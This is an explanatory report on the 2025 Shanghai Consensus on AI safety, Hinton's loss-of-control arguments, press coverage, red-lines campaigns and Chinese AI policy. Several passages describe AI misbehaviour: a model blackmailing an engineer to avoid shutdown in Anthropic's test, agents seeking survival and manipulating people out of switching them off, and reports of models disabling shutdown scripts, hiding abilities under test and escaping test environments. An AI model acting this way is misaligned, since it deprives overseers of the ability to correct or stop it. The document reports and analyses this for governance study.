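# The 2025 Shanghai Consensus on AI safety: its reception, its links to Chinese AI policy, and the debate over unofficial US–China talks

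## What the scientists signed and what Hinton said in Shanghai

The Shanghai Consensus is a joint statement on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. It came out of a meeting in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, and 32 scientists, policy experts and company staff from China and the West signed it. The signatories ask governments and researchers to keep advanced AI systems under human control and aligned, meaning that the systems pursue what their developers and users intend. They are concerned about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The best-known signatory is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. On 26 July, the day after the meeting ended, he spoke at the World AI Conference (WAIC), which Shanghai hosts each year with Chinese government backing.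 Premier Li Qiang also spoke there, and the conference published a Global AI Governance Action Plan.

### The earlier dialogues

The July meeting was the fourth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, the computer scientists Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Yaqin and Stuart Russell started the series in October 2023, and a fifth meeting followed in London in 2026. These meetings are track-two dialogues, in which experts and former officials talk without representing their governments. Official talks are track one, and talks that mix officials with outsiders are track 1.5. Track-two participants can't commit their governments to anything, so they can speak more freely.

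IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* gives the organisers' account of each meeting. At Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023, the participants called for coordinated global research and policy to prevent unacceptable risks from advanced AI. In Beijing, in March 2024, they proposed red lines under which nobody should develop a system that can replicate or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice, in September 2024, they described AI safety as a global public good and asked for emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers and research into verification.

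The Beijing signatories also took Cold War coordination among scientists and governments as their model, writing that it had helped to avert a thermonuclear catastrophe.

### What the signatories claim and demand

In Shanghai, the scientists argued that AI is fast approaching human intelligence and may pass it, and that there is already evidence of systems deceiving the people who built them, according to *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* (Gu, 2025), a report on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. They concluded that systems more intelligent than people may one day escape human control, or that criminals may misuse them, and that either could be catastrophic.

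In their most important claim, the signatories write that some of today's systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". A model has the capability if it can evade oversight when somebody sets it up to try, and the propensity if it tends to do so without being asked. Propensity is more worrying but much harder to establish, because researchers mostly look for it in scenarios they have built to bring it out.

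IDAIS mentions several examples and case studies in support of the sentence but doesn't name any in its summary. Hinton described an example of this kind of evidence in an interview with the journalist Hejuan Zhao, published in December as *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025). In his example, an AI system sees that an engineer may be about to turn it off, along with emails suggesting that the engineer is having an affair. It then threatens to expose the affair. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, had reported a test of this kind in May 2025, using an engineer and emails that its researchers had made up. The test supports a claim about propensity in a limited sense, because the model threatened blackmail without being told to, though the researchers had given it the material to do so.

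The signatories make three demands:

- Developers of advanced models should have to give safety assurance, through rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring both before and after release.
- The international community should set red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks.
- Researchers should develop "safe-by-design" systems, which are safe from the start and don't depend on protections that somebody adds later.

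*WAIC 2025*, a user-posted article on NetEase and so a weaker source, has more detail. According to the article, developers would have to accept third-party tests, disclose risks and ensure someone can switch a model off at any time, and the global body would be permanent.

These demands need different levels of international cooperation. A government can require safety assurance from companies in its own territory, whatever other governments do. Red lines need an agreement between countries and a way to check whether rival countries' laboratories comply. Safe-by-design research needs neither, but its success depends on a scientific advance that nobody could promise in 2025.

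Most of this was not new. The call for safety assurance comes from the Venice meeting, where IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* already contained the rule that developers "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. The idea goes back to the first meeting. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* quotes Bengio asking developers to show that their approach is safe before they train a system, and Russell adding that those who can't do so can't build it. The call for safe-by-design research has no direct counterpart in the organisers' summaries of the earlier meetings, although the scientists in Venice had asked for more safety funding. Gu sees the subject narrowing from the broad treatment of risk, governance and cooperation in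 Beijing to the alignment and control of general-purpose systems.

The clearest change from the earlier statements is that this one describes some risks as already present. *Special Edition*, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, points out that the earlier statements placed the risks largely in the future. (Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement.) In March 2024 the signatories wanted nobody to develop a system that could deceive its creators. Sixteen months later many of the same people wrote that some systems were already undermining their creators' control. Together, the two positions imply that developers had crossed one of the Beijing red lines, or come close to it, and that nobody had stopped them.

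### Who signed

The organisers list 32 names. Early press reports gave lower figures. Jin and Qian (2025) wrote of "over 20" experts in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, and Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* mentions Hinton and 20 others. Some names may have been added after these reports, but the organisers don't explain the difference.

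Three of the signatories hold the Turing Award: Hinton, Yao and Bengio, who took part remotely. The others include Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and governance specialists such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins and Robert Trager of Oxford. About half of the 32 work in China. Eight work for the three organisations that hosted the meeting: the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhou Bowen, who directs the laboratory, attended the meeting but is not listed as a signatory.

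Few signatories came from AI companies, which is a weakness in a statement whose first demand is addressed to developers. Sam Bowman of Anthropic is the only signatory on the staff of a leading Western developer, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of Stepfun, is the only one from a Chinese company that builds large general-purpose models. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, is also listed as an adviser to xAI. Zhipu AI's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research had signed the Beijing red lines, but neither signed in Shanghai.

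None of the 32 signatories is listed with a government post, but the organisers show no affiliation for four of them (Fu Ying, Dan Baer, Benjamin Prud'homme and Maria Eitel), so the list doesn't show whether those four held one. Fu is a former Chinese vice foreign minister and Baer a former American ambassador, and former officials like them are typical participants in track-two (unofficial) talks. The listed signatories closest to the Chinese state are Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Wei directs its AI institute. Concordia AI credits CAICT with an important role in safety evaluation, policy advice and standard-setting, so their views can reach regulators, but their signatures don't bind the ministry. The earlier Venice statement went further in involving government, since its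 signatories included Ong Chen Hui, a senior executive of Singapore's media and telecoms regulator.

### Hinton's argument

On 26 July, Hinton gave a speech titled "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?", apparently on his first visit to China. He argued more bluntly than the statement does that humans could lose control of AI, and he set out his argument in steps that listeners could judge separately.

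Hinton's argument begins with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in the world and don't just answer questions. According to Jin and Qian's report of the speech, he said that agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them, and that they will seek more control to achieve those goals. He explained why in his December interview. A useful agent must be able to set sub-goals, just as someone who wants to get to America must first get to an airport. An agent that no longer exists can't achieve anything, so survival is a sub-goal of almost any task, and a sufficiently intelligent agent will work this out even if nobody programmed it in. AI researchers call this idea instrumental convergence.

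Hinton thinks people won't switch off an AI system more intelligent than its operators, because it will talk them out of it. He told the audience that people would be like three-year-olds among adults, and just as easy to manipulate. He also told Zhao that cutting the system off from every channel except conversation would not help, because it would tell whoever held the kill switch that without the system the electricity would fail and the world would starve.

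Hinton then compared people today to someone who keeps a tiger cub as a pet. The cub is charming, but it will grow up, so the owner must either train it never to attack or get rid of it. Hinton said there is no way to get rid of AI, which leaves only training. Jin and Qian don't record his reasons, but he gave some in the December interview. Every country wants to have the smartest AI, and ever more money and talent are going into building it, so a country that gave up the technology would leave it to the others.

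The first step in Hinton's argument is probably the weakest. A perfect planner would protect itself, but a trained neural network may not behave like one, and only experiments can show how closely it does. The Consensus's claim about present systems therefore matters to his case, because if models already resist control in tests, the premise no longer rests on theory alone. Hinton is also less certain than he sounded in the speech. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent, and he told Zhao that on this subject everyone is "just making guesses".

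Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) records that Hinton used the tiger cub, along with the example of models that try to blackmail engineers, in an interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson on 9 July, more than two weeks before he spoke in Shanghai. He therefore did not write the argument for a Chinese audience.

### From a shared interest to cooperation

Hinton also drew a political conclusion in Shanghai, that countries would cooperate to prevent an AI takeover. "People cooperate when interests are aligned," he told Jin and Qian in an interview. In his view, no country wants AI to take over from people, so a country that found a good way to prevent it would be happy to tell the rest. He suggested that each country do its own research into how to make AI beneficial and share the results with everyone.

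Under the scheme described in the later interview with Zhao, a research institute in each country would get access to that country's most intelligent system and test techniques for making it not want to take over. The institute would then publish the techniques that work, without revealing anything about how the system itself works. One attraction of the scheme is that it needs very little trust. An institute can test a technique from abroad on its own country's model, whereas a government that agrees to a red line has to find out whether the other side is keeping to it.

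The scheme depends on Hinton's premise that making AI safe is "more or less independent" of making it smarter. If that is wrong, a government that shares a safety technique also gives away an advantage. There is some reason to doubt the premise. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model on the ratings, began largely as alignment research but also helped turn language models into commercial products. A technique for making a superintelligent system reliably benevolent might well make it more useful too.

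Hinton's picture of countries gladly sharing what they find also leaves open whether they would use the methods they share. If the best technique made a model slower or less capable, every government would want its rivals to adopt it but would be tempted to hold back itself.

Hinton himself has large doubts about how far countries will cooperate. He told Zhao that they will work together to prevent an AI takeover, and to keep AI from making new viruses easy to create, because their interests coincide on both. He said their interests are opposed on cyberattacks, fake videos and lethal autonomous weapons, and that there is "no way they're going to cooperate" on those. He also does not expect the United States to take part while Donald Trump is president, because he thinks Trump wants complete dominance in AI and is "impossible to collaborate with". He hoped for a group of European countries,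 perhaps with Singapore and South Korea. China might be an important partner in it, and the United States might join later.

That is a serious concession. In July Hinton claimed that all countries share the interest and would therefore share the solution. By December he was leaving out, for the time being, the country where most of the leading developers are based. By his own account, then, a common interest is not enough, and leaders must also believe in the danger and care about it more than about winning. Hinton thinks China's leaders are better placed to see this because many of them trained as engineers. He is guessing at their beliefs from their education, and people who trained as engineers may still want to win.

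Hinton has also moved away from the language of the statement he signed. The Shanghai signatories want human control, but in December he called it hopeless to think of people as the boss of a more intelligent AI. He said the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, so developers should build systems that care about people as a mother cares about her baby. He also said that talk of alignment always confuses him, because people's values conflict. He rejects kill switches, while the version of the demands on NetEase includes a way to turn a model off at any time. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because an off switch may work on the models of 2025 and fail on something far more intelligent. But the Consensus is a poor guide to the point Hinton cares about most, which is that a system much smarter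 than people could take over if it wanted to, so developers have to make sure that it doesn't want to.

### The meetings with officials

Hinton also made his case directly to Chinese officials. On 24 July he, Yao, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie of Microsoft met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. Concordia AI reports that Hinton met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, during the conference.

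The official English account of the first meeting, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), is bland. Chen describes AI as a strategic priority for the city and hopes governance will steer it in a beneficial, safe and equitable direction. Hinton and the other guests praise Shanghai's progress and hope for deeper exchanges. In the readout that Concordia AI quotes, the guests add that progress "must be balanced with safety". The account of the meeting with Long comes closest to Hinton's subject, as Hinton tells the vice minister that AI "poses multiple safety risks and must remain under human control".

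None of these accounts mentions deception, takeover or the Shanghai Consensus, or names a specific risk. Hinton made a second WAIC appearance on 26 July, in a public conversation with Zhou Bowen. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025) covers that session as an event about AI in scientific research and does not mention Hinton's warnings.

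Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control in private, since he discussed it so much in his public speeches. Hinton's own recollection supports this. Chang and Hsiao's *AI guru warns superintelligence could endanger humanity; praises China's AI governance* relays a Financial Times interview in which he speaks of discussing AI's dangers in Shanghai and says that many Chinese officials understand the existential risk well. There is no record of what he said to Chen or Long, or of what they replied. It is also unclear whether either man received the statement. IDAIS reports that the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials after their technical discussions, but does not name the officials, and Chen met Hinton the day before the dialogue ended.

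The gaps in the readouts are weak evidence that officials wanted to keep the subject quiet. The officials did not publicly endorse Hinton's warning, but he gave it from the main stage of a conference that the Chinese government backs, and Yicai, a Shanghai business news service, reported it under a headline about AI takeover.

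## How the press and specialists read the Shanghai meetings

The Shanghai Consensus got little press coverage of its own. Most journalists covering Shanghai that week wrote about WAIC, Li Qiang's proposal for a global AI organisation and Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub. Specialists disagreed about what the week meant. Some saw scientists from rival countries coming to agree about extreme risks, some saw a Chinese bid for leadership, and some thought there was much more talk about safety than action by AI companies.

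### Who reported the statement

Three web searches in December 2026 found reports of the statement only in Chinese outlets and in Concordia AI's newsletter. One search was for coverage in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, and found none. No search was specifically for reports by the news agency Reuters. The searches show that coverage was thin, but they can't rule out a report in a Western newspaper.

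Even in China, most reporters mentioned the statement only in passing. Gu's report for Huanqiu, published on 29 July, was the only one mainly about it. The article on NetEase, which the investor site Gelonghui also carried, listed the three demands partway through a roundup of WAIC speeches. Jin and Qian mentioned the statement at the end of their report on Hinton, and Pandaily gave it one sentence. Jin (2025) gave it a paragraph in an interview with Andrew Yao, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, and wrongly wrote that the scientists had drawn it up during WAIC.

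Gu and Jin both present the statement as the first call on the world's governments and researchers to keep AI aligned and under human control. This gives the statement too much credit, since many of the same scientists had already signed the Beijing red lines, which Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* covered at the time.

Yicai and Pandaily both reported the text in English, so language doesn't explain why other English-language outlets in China passed over it. Sixth Tone's *As AI Booms, China Proposes Global Governance Body for Ethical Oversight* quotes Hinton's tiger analogy and then turns to video generators and financial technology. TechNode's *China proposes new global AI cooperation organization headquarter planned in Shanghai* (2025) mentions Hinton and Eric Schmidt but not the statement. China Daily's *Global efforts on AI governance stressed* (2025)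 uses "consensus" to mean a general agreement at WAIC that countries should work together, which a casual reader could easily have confused with the Shanghai Consensus.

The earlier dialogues received more coverage abroad. A New York Times newsletter by Meaghan Tobin covered the Venice statement of September 2024 in some detail, including a proposal for national authorities to register the AI systems within their borders. Timing probably reduced coverage of the Shanghai dialogue, which ended the day before WAIC opened. A lack of well-known names can't explain the difference, because the Shanghai signatories were at least as famous. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) shows that international reporters had a speech by China's premier to cover that weekend, days after Donald Trump had published a plan to secure American dominance in AI. A fourth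 statement that largely repeated the first three was easy to leave out.

As a result, most commentary on "Shanghai" is commentary on the conference. Only Concordia AI offered an interpretation of the statement itself.

### Scientists agreeing about extreme risks

Concordia AI, whose chief executive was a signatory, took the meeting as a sign that prominent experts in China and abroad increasingly agree about how serious the extreme risks of AI are. The signatures alone are weak evidence for this, because people who accept an invitation to a dialogue on AI safety are likely to worry about it already, and several signatories had been signing such statements since 2023.

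In Concordia AI's account, the stronger evidence of convergence comes from people outside the dialogue. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, had not spoken in public about the safety of the most advanced systems before. At WAIC he warned that once AI takes charge of its own training, it could develop beyond what people can forecast or control. He added that rushing AI into use may give a company or country a temporary advantage but weaken human oversight. Because he was new to the public debate and had access to the leadership, his warning is better evidence of convergence than another signature from Yoshua Bengio. However, Concordia counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance at WAIC 2025, up from 15 the year before, so the subject had gained more prominent speakers but not much more of the programme.

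Yao told Yicai he was concerned because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. A programmer can prove that a conventional sorting algorithm will sort any list correctly, but nobody can prove that a large neural network will behave well on every input. Yao, who won his Turing Award for work on the theory of computation, thinks this lack of guarantees matters more as general-purpose AI gets closer and finds more commercial uses. He also said that Shanghai had the timing, location and people to attract foreign experts and become one of the world's most important centres for safety governance.

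Yao may well be right about Shanghai, but he is not neutral, since his institute co-hosted the dialogue. His remark also shows how easily scientific concern and local ambition fit together. A city that wants to lead in AI governance has good reason to host scientists worried about AI, and the scientists gain a platform and access to officials.

The same group's next statement, signed in London in 2026, concentrated on cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University. The signatories warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They still mentioned loss of control, but as one of the broader challenges ahead. The scientists had shifted their emphasis towards dangers that governments find easier to recognise.

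### A Chinese bid for leadership

Many Western journalists saw the week mainly as a contest between Beijing and Washington. WIRED noted that xAI was the only major American AI laboratory to send staff to WAIC. In her Bloomberg column *China's AI Strategy Relies on Frenzy and Frenemies*, Thorbecke saw a stark contrast between the two countries' strategies. An expert quoted by CNBC said that China was sticking to a multilateral approach while the United States was building its own camp.

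The CNBC quotation comes from *China issues action plan for global AI governance*, a report for the state-run Global Times in which Zhang and Chen (2025) complained that Western media were casting China's plan as a move in a US–China competition. Their sources said that AI should be a tool for collaboration and that China wanted to share it with countries short of computing power and talent. But one of them, an unnamed Chinese expert, also called the race "less a duel of technologies than a contest of visions", to be decided by whose path appeals to the rest of the world. The expert thus largely accepted that the two countries were competing, and clearly thought China was winning.

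The claim that China was filling a gap left by Washington is the weaker part of this interpretation. Zhang and Chen trace the Chinese programme to a governance initiative of October 2023 and a capacity-building plan of September 2024, both from before Trump returned to office. Concordia AI found Li's main messages at WAIC 2025 very similar to those in his 2024 speech. The American absence probably made China's existing offer more noticeable.

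Events since then support the view that China wants to lead. In July 2026, Xi Jinping attended WAIC for the first time, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that he said in his speech that China aims to take a leading role in setting global AI standards.

All of this describes the conference much better than it does the Shanghai Consensus. The dialogues did not begin in China, and much of the statement repeats what the scientists had already agreed elsewhere. An Anthropic researcher signed the statement, so American laboratories had a slightly greater presence in the dialogue than at WAIC. China gained prestige by hosting the scientists, but there is no sign that it shaped what they wrote.

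### Talk ahead of the industry

The entrepreneurs at WAIC were less interested in safety than the main-stage speakers were. Some told WIRED privately that scaling up their models and making a profit came first. Private remarks to one magazine are thin evidence, but what people said openly at the conference supports them. Thorbecke overheard debates about how different companies' agents could work together, which models developers liked best, and whether humanoid robots were tools or companions. An executive at the Shanghai company Midu told local media, Sixth Tone reported, that attention had shifted from the size of models to how well they worked in real applications.

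A year later the Asia Society, an American institution that studies China's AI policy, published a more systematic account, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). In it, Alvin Wang Graylin found that China's leading developers generally treated safety as compliance with government rules, and rarely as a research priority of their own. They gave little priority to loss of control. Several people told him that American chip restrictions made this worse, because a laboratory short of computing power will test less thoroughly. Companies that want more chips have an interest in making that argument, though it isn't obviously wrong.

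Graylin's findings are consistent with the near-absence of Chinese developers from the list of signatories, but they don't show that Chinese companies are unusual. Profit and scale matter to American developers too, and their leaders can warn about AI's dangers while building it. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that the heads of major AI firms went to the United Nations in September 2026 and asked for regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the meeting that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Industry leaders were discussing the risks by then, but their request for rules doesn't show that their companies would follow them.

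### Triolo's forecast

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who attended WAIC in both years, told WIRED in 2025 that, with the United States absent, China, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the European Union would together lead the work on guardrails for the most advanced models.

The closest thing to such a coalition appeared in September 2026, led by Finland and Norway. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The first signatories included Singapore's prime minister and the Commission's president, but nobody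 signed for China, the United Kingdom or the United States, although the list stayed open.

Singapore came closest to the role Triolo had in mind for it. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that governments should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards. Such a treaty, like the UN's climate convention, sets out principles and institutions first. Balakrishnan thought superpower rivalry and the money at stake made it too late to ask for a halt, and he compared safeguards to the brakes on a fast car.

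China instead founded WAICO with 28 other countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Triolo himself wrote after WAIC 2026 that China was building a "parallel" system for evaluating advanced models while the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore developed theirs. He was hopeful that the two sides could share methods, but that would fall well short of leading together.

The American absence on which Triolo had based his forecast did not last either. By the summer of 2026 he was expecting American and Chinese officials to discuss guardrails in September. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reported that AI executives signed an accord to police themselves at the end of September, after a meeting at the White House. Triolo correctly predicted that other governments would organise without waiting for Washington and that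 Singapore and the EU would take part, but he was wrong, at least by late 2026, that China would share the lead.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Shanghai demand for verifiable red lines reached a much larger public two months later, during the UN General Assembly of September 2025. CeSIA and The Future Society's *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) asked governments to agree on such limits and have them working, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. CeSIA is a French AI safety centre, and The Future Society is a nonprofit that works on AI governance.

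At least nine of the 32 Shanghai signatories also signed the Call: Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell, Xue Lan, Gillian Hadfield, Robert Trager, Max Tegmark and Dan Hendrycks. The Call drew more support from companies than the Shanghai statement had. Its signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton; and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. None of this shows that Shanghai led to the Call. The organisers cite the 2024 Beijing statement among their precedents.

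More than 300 prominent people could sign the Call partly because it doesn't say where the lines should be. The organisers give examples and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Some concern what people do with AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons. Others concern what a system can do, such as copying itself without permission or continuing to run when people have lost control and want to shut it down. The second kind is closer to the Shanghai scientists' concerns and harder to police, because inspectors have to find out what a model can do as well as how its owner uses it. The organisers propose a treaty, national regulators with powers to punish violations, and a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

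The Call set a deadline of the end of 2026 for an agreement with enforcement. Under the organisers' suggested timetable, however, success by then could mean a General Assembly resolution that welcomed a set of red lines and invited negotiations, or a statement by willing ministers that opened treaty talks. Either would only start the process of reaching such an agreement.

Even the softer version was facing difficulties by the autumn. The organisers had hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026 and define them more fully at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. They held a workshop in Delhi during the summit, but mention no endorsement by states in their account of progress. The Geneva dialogue took place on 6–7 July. Graylin reports that it received more than 1,500 submissions, in which most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments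 gave priority to building up their own AI capacity. This difference probably explains much of the delay, since governments would have to negotiate the red lines.

The organisers say they held six workshops in five countries and had contact with diplomats from more than twenty. They also report that the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, came up at every workshop. This is useful groundwork, though people who attend workshops on red lines are likely to have similar dangers in mind.

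On 24 September, the organisers published the *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 2026), which recalled the deadline, welcomed the Finnish and Norwegian initiative and urged governments to open negotiations "now". Its first demand was a new one, for a limit on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) until developers can do it safely.

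Companies were more willing to make promises. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. This promise is similar to one of the red lines the organisers had suggested. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA thought the text was too weak to be effective.

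By early December, with less than four weeks left before the deadline, governments had no agreement on red lines. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had in effect set a new deadline. On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that he wanted countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within twelve months.

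## How far Chinese policy shares the scientists' concerns

Since July 2025, Chinese leaders and regulators have spoken more openly about the danger of losing control of AI, and their technical guidance now covers many of the behaviours that worried the Shanghai scientists. They have turned very little of this into law. The Action Plan published the day after the dialogue ended is mostly about spreading the technology, so it is a poor guide to their thinking about the most advanced systems.

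### The Action Plan

China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), whose official English text comes from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 13 points, and only the tenth is mainly about safety. Most of the others concern wider use of AI, including its adoption in industry and public services, new data centres and clean power, shared data, open-source software and common technical standards. Point 12 is a request for the leading AI countries to help developing ones with infrastructure, joint laboratories and training.

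In point 10, the drafters sensibly call for risk assessments, a system for testing AI, stricter management of riskier uses, shared information about threats, and more investment in making models safe and interpretable (so that people can tell why a model produces what it does). But they write "we need to" throughout and never say which company or ministry has to do what.

The Chinese government wants the United Nations to be the "main channel" for governing AI, and it supports a UN scientific panel and a UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It also insists on respect for national sovereignty, which would be hard to reconcile with international inspectors checking whether a country's laboratories keep to red lines.

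The conference and its High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance published the plan, and the ministry posted it. Concordia AI considers the plan's practical effect uncertain because it didn't come directly from the central government and names no bodies to carry it out. The closest thing to such a body is the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University, which opened at the same ceremony. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025), the centre works on capacity building and policy coordination. As a university centre, it has no power to require developers to test their models.

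| Subject | Shanghai Consensus | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assurance | Developers must show that advanced models are safe, before and after release | Risk assessment and a testing system, with no stated duty for developers |
| Red lines | Global limits on what AI systems may do | None |
| Verification | Outsiders can check compliance, and an international body coordinates | Platforms for recognising other countries' safety assessments, as part of capacity building |
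| Safe-by-design research | One of the three demands | More investment in interpretability, transparency and safety |
| Loss of control | The central concern | No mention, though "controllability" is a general aim |
| Development aid | Not among the demands | A main theme |
| Open source | Not among the demands | Strong support, with safety guidelines for open-source communities |

The two texts agree most on testing and research and least on loss of control. The Action Plan calls for aligning AI governance only with "development goals".

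The Shanghai text can hardly have shaped a plan that came out a day later. Earlier dialogues might have, because some participants also advise the Chinese state. Xue Lan, for example, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. But everything in the plan can be explained without them, since Chinese diplomats had been asking for UN-led governance and help for developing countries since at least 2023.

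### From Li Qiang's proposal to WAICO

Premier Li Qiang told WAIC in 2025 that people should always control AI. According to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, the urgent problems he described were fragmented governance and unequal access to computing power and chips. He proposed a global AI cooperation organisation as a remedy. Official media said its aims were cooperation on innovation, a smaller AI gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinated governance.

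A year later the proposal became the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Graylin and colleagues report that 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's WAIC opened. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that Xi Jinping used the conference to promise 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese AI tool that gives early warning of dangerous weather.

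Analysts disagree about what WAICO is for. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng and Chan that it could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. The most suspicious reading is that China wants to set standards and make poorer countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. Others point out that the UN secretary-general wants a new global fund to provide the same things, training and access to computing power, so the two efforts could merge. Graylin thinks the suspicious reading is right about China's intentions and the friendlier one is right about the actual work. He would rather have Western governments send observers to WAICO than boycott it.

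The organisation may also achieve little. The Jamestown Foundation found in August that little was known about its role. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 conference, describes it as Xi's bet that developing countries will want an alternative to institutions they did not help build. China has had little success with such organisations before. Schaefer finds this offer more attractive than most, but wants to see a broader range of countries join before she believes it is gaining traction.

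None of the promised programmes involves checking advanced models, which is the main gap given the Shanghai scientists' aims. WAICO could take on that role, because Chinese standard-setters have since named it as a place to align governance rules and technical standards.

A review from the Fudan centre by Yao Xu (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, describes China's work around the Action Plan so far as cooperation with multilateral bodies, open-source models, capacity building, digital infrastructure and industrial applications. Yao Xu (who is not the Shanghai signatory Andrew Yao) calls security risks a "bottom-line issue" and recommends clear red lines, but does not list safety testing as part of this work.

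### Xi's speech and the rules since 2025

Xi went further than Li in his WAIC speech of 17 July 2026, saying that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, identifies this as Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. He had raised the danger at a Politburo study session in January, but in relation to future technologies in general.

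The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces Chinese regulators' concern about this risk to September 2024, when the first AI Safety Governance Framework did not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. The red lines that the scientists had proposed in Beijing six months earlier also included self-replication and power-seeking. The scientists may have influenced the framework, but the same scenarios were already common in English-language research.

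Version 2.0 followed in September 2025, less than two months after the Shanghai meeting. It added a sudden "leap" in intelligence to the scenario and made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The basic scenario was already a year old, so the change is hard to credit to the Shanghai Consensus.

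The third version is the closest any official Chinese text has come to the scientists' position. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released it on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes industry reports of models that disabled their shutdown script, hid their abilities once they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. This is very close to the signatories' claim that some systems already undermine their creators' control. The framework also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, perhaps beyond what people can foresee or control, and calls for agreed principles for catastrophic risks.

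The drafters also reused Xi's July wording on laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost phrase for phrase, so within two months the speech had reached the people who write technical guidance.

But the Framework is guidance, and it's hard to find anything stronger on these risks:

- An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law brought AI into the statute, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that it creates no new binding obligations for developers.
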